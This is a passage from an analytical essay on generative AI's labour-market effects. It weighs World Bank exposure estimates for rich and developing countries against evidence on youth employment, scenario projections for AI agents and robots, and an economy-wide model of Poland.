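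The records also provide some support for separating automation from augmentation, as the World Bank does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people use Claude to measure how often AI does a task for the worker and how often it helps the worker do it. An increase of one standard deviation in the first kind of use was associated with 10% lower employment growth for the youngest workers. The second kind was associated with flat or rising employment, particularly for workers over 40. Because these measures come from recorded use, the results support the distinction in general but don't show that the ILO–NASK index separates the two correctly.

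How large is the loss compared with the number of exposed jobs? People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. The difference between falling by 11% and growing by 10% is 21 points, so the shortfall is at most:

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 1.2% of jobs

The shortfall would be less than a tenth of the World Bank's 14.2% even if AI caused all of it and none of these young people found other work. The 14.2% could still be right, because it isn't tied to a date, but the gap shows that an exposure figure can be far larger than the job losses of the first few years.

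SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and the United Kingdom, beginning in 2022.

### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

A gap between exposed and unexposed occupations could have a cause other than AI. Fortune (2026) reports that critics immediately challenged the first version of the ADP study, and that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Their objection is reasonable because the Federal Reserve began raising rates only eight months before ChatGPT appeared.

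Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the gap by controlling for how strongly each occupation responds to them. In the regression for workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth in the most exposed fifth was 17.9 percentage points lower than in the least exposed fifth without this control and 17.8 points lower with it. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction work, which has little AI exposure. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and then fell. This is fairly strong evidence against interest rates as the main cause, although the sensitivity measure uses rate changes from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

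Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When the team also took account of the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference fell from 18 points to 9. In the sample of firms that begins in 2021, it fell from 19 points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI could have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI is good at the sort of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education may remove part of AI's own effect. The data can't separate the two explanations, and the team treats the two estimates as a range.

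Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. Some of that fall was a return to normal after the pandemic, but relative employment was already back near its 2018–19 level in November 2022, when a simple correction should have ended.

The result may also apply less well outside ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms with many exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey of households. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points, and differ mostly in education, health and public administration. The effect is therefore probably real in business offices,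 but its size across the American economy is uncertain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and say they do not estimate AI's causal effect. The same caution should apply to the studies of job advertisements, which use stronger causal language. Anything else that hit replaceable office work in late 2022 would appear in those estimates as an effect of ChatGPT. The developing-country results have been tested for such alternative causes far less than the American ones.

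### Is there a threefold gap in losses?

The World Bank's ratio of 3.2 compares how many jobs are exposed. The studies of advertisements estimate how much demand falls in a given kind of work. A country's total loss depends on both:

share of all jobs lost = share exposed × share of exposed jobs lost

The table applies some invented loss rates to the World Bank's exposure figures.

| Share of exposed jobs lost | Loss in high-income countries | Loss in developing countries | Ratio |
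|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in both | 0.71% of jobs | 0.23% of jobs | 3.2 |
| 5% in rich countries, 1% in developing | 0.71% | 0.045% | 16 |
| 5% in rich countries, 10% in developing | 0.71% | 0.45% | 1.6 |

Exposed jobs are three times as common in rich countries, but evidence from 84 economies suggests that they don't disappear at the same rate everywhere. If replaceable work has declined much less in developing countries, the gap in actual job losses so far is probably wider than threefold. This would be consistent with slower adoption in developing countries, and perhaps with lower wages.

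The outcome in the last row is less likely for developing countries as a group, but it could occur in some of them. In a country that sells office services abroad, a large share of exposed jobs depends on foreign clients, who can adopt AI at a rich country's pace. Losing a tenth of Philippine outsourcing jobs would reduce national employment by more than the 0.23% in the first row, even if the country lost no other exposed jobs.

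The existing studies can't be combined into a measured ratio. The American gap covers people aged 22 to 25 on the payrolls of mostly large firms, the South Asian one covers job advertisements at firms with different levels of exposure, and the cross-country one covers replaceable occupations. For a proper test, researchers would count the workers in the World Bank's gradients 3 and 4 in each country before and after 2022, compare the change with earlier trends, and look separately at new hires and at jobs that serve foreign customers. They could do this now in rich countries with detailed records, but it would be much harder in India, whose survey lacks detailed occupation codes.

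## What more capable AI would do to the gap

The 14.2% and 4.5% figures depend on what generative AI could do when the ILO and NASK scored occupations for their 2025 index. An accountant's score of 0.51 won't change as the technology improves unless someone scores the job again. The gap between rich and developing countries could therefore widen, narrow or reverse, depending on which jobs AI becomes able to do next.

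In its chapter on jobs, the World Bank projects two changes to 2035: more occupations become exposed, and more people use AI.

### More exposed occupations

The World Bank's team ranks occupations by exposure score and assumes that a fixed percentage of the unexposed ones become exposed each year. The rate is 2.5% in the "moderate" scenario and 10% in the "advanced" one. If U is the share of occupations that are unexposed today and r is the yearly rate, the share exposed after ten years is:

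1 − U(1 − r)^10

The index has 112 exposed occupations out of 427, so U is about 0.74. The formula gives 43% of occupations for the moderate scenario and 74% for the advanced one, close to the 75% that the World Bank reports.

A third scenario combines moderate progress with a 40-year shift by developing countries towards the occupational mix of rich ones.

Nayyar and colleagues then apply these scenarios to employment data from 48 countries, 18 of them high-income. They list only two sets of employment totals, one for high-income countries and one for all the others, so the results don't show differences between countries such as Mali and Brazil.

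| Scenario for 2035 | Developing countries, jobs exposed | Gap to high-income countries | Implied share in high-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 25% | 21 points | 46% |
| Moderate with structural change | Just over 30% | 16 points | About 46% |
| Advanced | Over 50% | 27 points | Over 77% |

The gap today is 11 points in this sample, so it grows in every scenario. The ratio changes much less. In the headline figures, rich countries now have 1.6 times the total exposure of developing ones. That would be about 1.8 times in the moderate scenario and 1.5 times in the advanced one. All these figures combine automation with augmentation, so they don't show how the automation-only figures of 14.2% and 4.5% would change.

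The World Bank's advanced scenario assumes breakthroughs in "physical AI" that would expose farm and factory work to AI. But the calculation just moves further down a list of occupations ranked by exposure to generative AI, and robots are unlikely to become capable of jobs in that order. A chatbot could do little of the work in either packing identical boxes or repairing a roof, but packing is probably far easier for a robot. Bricklayers, with a score of 0.09, could well be in the quarter of occupations that remain unexposed. The "over 50%" therefore comes from an assumed rate rather than an estimate of what robots will be able to do.

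The team considers the moderate scenario the most likely, but its rate is also an assumption. The scenario adds only about eight occupations in the first year. Real progress may be less steady, because one new ability can affect many occupations at once.

### Faster adoption

The projection measures adoption by the share of the population that uses ChatGPT. In the baseline scenario, use spreads much as the internet did and reaches 95% of people in high-income countries and 75% in developing ones by 2055. The gap between the two groups would grow from 24 percentage points to 46 by 2035. In the faster scenario, use rises in a straight line to 95% in both groups by 2055.

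Adoption in developing countries would increase more than tenfold by 2035 in the baseline and nearly twentyfold in the faster scenario. Advanced technical progress would raise exposure only fourfold, so the World Bank concludes that adoption matters more.

The comparison between growth in adoption and growth in exposure is weak because they start from very different levels. If adoption rises in a straight line to 95% over 30 years, it covers a third of the distance in the first ten. If that brings it to nearly 20 times its starting level, fewer than 2% of people in developing countries used ChatGPT at the start. Exposure in those countries is already 20.7% on the headline figures, so it could not rise fivefold even if AI could do every job. The World Bank may still be right about adoption, since a tool has little effect where hardly anyone uses it.

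Firms in developing countries seem to think their gains from AI depend heavily on how fast it develops. In the World Bank's 2026 survey, managers estimated how much AI would raise their output over three years with the same number of workers. In the six developing countries, the average answer was 2% if AI develops slowly and 21% if it develops rapidly. The corresponding figures for American firms were 3% and 8%.

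### Agents that do office work

The index scores each task separately, but AI agents, such as the programming assistants Claude Code and Codex, carry out a series of tasks towards a goal and decide on the next step as they go. In many office jobs, the worker's remaining role is to connect the tasks by finding the right file, noticing that a figure looks wrong, or sending the result to the right person. If agents take over this part too, jobs could move from augmentation exposure to automation exposure.

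Small increases in task scores would move many occupations into the group with automation exposure. If every task score rose by 0.10, all 44 occupations in gradient 2 would pass the cutoff of 0.5, and the number with automation exposure would rise from 51 to at least 95. Systems analysts would go from 0.49 to 0.59, and shopkeepers from 0.43 to 0.53. But a uniform rise is too crude an assumption, because an AI agent could order a shopkeeper's stock and keep the accounts, but somebody would still have to fill the shelves.

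How much would this change the ratio between rich and developing countries? Suppose a share x of jobs with augmentation exposure moves to automation exposure in rich countries, and a share y in developing ones:

ratio = (14.2 + 18.7x) / (4.5 + 16.2y)

The table is an illustration, since nobody has estimated x or y.

| Share of augmentation jobs that move | High-income countries, automation exposure | Developing countries, automation exposure | Ratio |
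|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 4.5% | 3.2 |
| 25% in both | 18.9% | 8.6% | 2.2 |
| 50% in both | 23.6% | 12.6% | 1.9 |
| 50% in rich countries, 20% in developing | 23.6% | 7.7% | 3.0 |

If more capable AI turned the same fraction of augmentation jobs into automation jobs everywhere, the ratio of rich countries' automation share to developing countries' would fall quickly. Developing countries have almost as large a share of augmentation jobs as rich ones but start with a far smaller share of automation jobs. The gap in percentage points would still grow slightly.

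The last row is probably closer to what office agents would do. Many of the augmentation jobs in developing countries belong to shop assistants, drivers and stallholders, whose work an agent on a computer can't take over. The ratio stays at 3.2 if y is about 37% of x, and falls only if y is larger. So agents could raise automation exposure in both groups of countries while the ratio stays close to three.

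In the 2026 survey, 24% of American firms already used AI agents or automated processes with AI, compared with an average of 10% in the six developing countries. The survey groups agents that act independently with simpler workflow automation, and it counts a firm whether it has automated one small process or most of an office. The figures therefore show where firms are trying this technology, but not how many jobs it can do.

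### Robots that do manual work

Farm, factory and construction jobs keep the share of jobs at risk low in developing countries. About 79.3% of jobs there have no meaningful exposure to generative AI, compared with 67.1% in rich countries. Robots able to do manual work would affect these unexposed jobs, which far outnumber the jobs that AI agents doing office work would affect.

In this second illustration, some of the unexposed jobs move directly to automation exposure and everything else stays the same.

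| Share of unexposed jobs that move | High-income countries, automation exposure | Developing countries, automation exposure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in both | 20.9% | 12.4% | 1.7 |
| 25% in both | 31.0% | 24.3% | 1.3 |
| 50% in both | 47.8% | 44.2% | 1.1 |
| 10% in rich countries, 30% in developing | 20.9% | 28.3% | 0.7 |

If robots could do the same share of unexposed jobs in rich and developing countries, the two groups would not draw level until that share reached about 80%. But the shares would probably differ, because unexposed work in rich countries includes a lot of care and repair, while in poor countries much more of it is farming. If robots could do a tenth of the unexposed jobs in rich countries, the ranking would reverse once they could do just over a fifth of those in developing countries. A machine that could plant, weed and harvest on ordinary farms might be enough.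 The result would look like the World Bank's 2016 ranking, which included robots and put developing countries at greater risk.

A single new AI ability, such as driving, could change the ratio. Drivers currently count towards augmentation exposure, but the World Bank gives self-driving cars as an early example of agentic AI, and a self-driving car does most of a driver's job. If drivers, at about 1.5% of employment, moved to automation exposure in both groups of countries, the ratio would fall from 3.2 to 2.6 (15.7 ÷ 6.0).

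The World Bank warns that as robots learn to do complex tasks, low wages could become less of an advantage in manufacturing. Some developing countries would then find it harder to create factory jobs through exports. Like the white-collar bypass, this loss would not show up in a count of existing jobs.

### An economy-wide model of Poland

Even a perfectly updated exposure score would leave out wages, prices, investment and workers who change jobs. A World Bank team has built a model, MANAGE-AI, that includes them, and applied it first to Poland. It is a computable general equilibrium model, which represents a whole economy as a set of linked markets and calculates how they adjust to a change. According to Digital Watch's *The macroeconomic impacts of AI*, the model takes its task data from the ILO–NASK index, so it starts from the same scores that underlie the 14.2% and 4.5% figures.

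The model divides what firms use to produce goods and services into two bundles:

output = F(hardware, software)

hardware = G(physical labour, capital)

software = H(cognitive labour, AI and digital tools)

AI can replace cognitive labour, but it complements physical labour and machines. Cheaper AI can therefore reduce demand for clerks while increasing demand for builders and machines. Automation and augmentation proceed at different rates in each occupation and sector. In routine office jobs, automation can lower employment and pay, while augmentation raises pay where workers are still better than AI at part of the job. AI can also let more people enter a job by reducing the skill it requires.

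The World Bank's *AI could boost Poland's economy by up to 12% by 2035* (2026) reports that AI could raise the country's real GDP by between 1.3% and 12.1% by that year. The outcome depends on how quickly firms invest and workers adapt, and an economy that adopts AI late doesn't recover the gains it missed. Only 8% of Polish firms use AI now. The gains also tend to go to owners of capital, which a count of exposed jobs could not show.

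Poland's projected job shortfall depends mainly on whether people can move to other work. TVP World's *World Bank*, a news report on the study, puts the shortfall by 2035 at 3,000 jobs if workers and new entrants can move easily between sectors, and 341,000 if they can't. In both cases, about 2.3 million of Poland's roughly 17 million workers (13.5%) are in occupations exposed to automation. The larger shortfall equals about 15% of those jobs, and the smaller one about 0.1%.

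Losses in one industry can also be large even when the national total is small. With high mobility, construction employment grows, but employment in finance and insurance falls 24.8% below the baseline, even though finance has some of the largest gains in output.

In *How to measure the economy-wide impact of AI*, Gmyrek describes the project as a move from asking which occupations are exposed to asking what happens when changes in those occupations interact with wages, investment and labour mobility. The model is better suited to the second question than an exposure percentage is, but it needs many more assumptions, and its GDP results vary ninefold depending on them. It also assumes that AI can replace only cognitive labour, so it can represent office agents but not robots that replace farm workers.

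Poland's automation exposure is close to the 14.2% average for rich countries, so Poland is a poor guide to countries where exposure is near 4.5%. Economists already use the standard MANAGE model in more than 50 countries, so the World Bank could run the AI version for a developing economy. The assumption about mobility would need particular care there, because a clerk who loses a job in a poor country may become a street trader, avoiding unemployment but usually earning less.

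### Would cheap labour and weak infrastructure delay the change?

In these scenarios, better AI could still take a long time to reach poor countries, where wages are low and electricity and internet connections are often poor. But exposure doesn't depend on adoption, so the 4.5% would rise as soon as researchers rescored the occupations, even if no farmer had bought a robot. Developing countries could then have as much automation exposure as rich ones but lose far fewer jobs for many years, which would make the exposure percentages an even worse guide to displacement.

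The reply is strongest for robots on farms and building sites, which cost money to buy, power and repair. Most farms in poor countries are also small, so an expensive machine would stand idle for much of the year unless farmers shared it.

Office agents need little new equipment, so there is less reason to expect rich countries to adopt them first. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria report using AI at about the same rate as American firms, and at a higher rate than firms in Mexico and Thailand, which are richer than Kenya and Nigeria. National income is therefore an unreliable guide to how soon formal businesses adopt AI.

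AI use among the wider population does support the idea of a delay. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) finds little sign that AI use is spreading beyond a small professional group in developing economies, and one obstacle it identifies is that English is not an official language. But that group includes accountants and systems analysts, whose jobs agents could take over, and their employers may be among the first to use agents.

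Any delay would also be longer in some countries than in others. ChatGPT use in upper-middle-income countries is already much closer to rich-country levels than it is in low-income countries, so a long delay is plausible in Mali but much less so in Brazil.

This delay would be short for outsourced work, because the firms that adopt AI are abroad. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, especially in occupations that AI can easily replace. This is a single platform, and some clients may have moved to others. Capable robots in rich countries could similarly replace factory workers in developing ones. Low wages protect a garment worker in Bangladesh less from a sewing robot in Ohio than from one in Dhaka, because clothes made in Ohio reach American buyers without the overseas shipping, tariffs and weeks of waiting.
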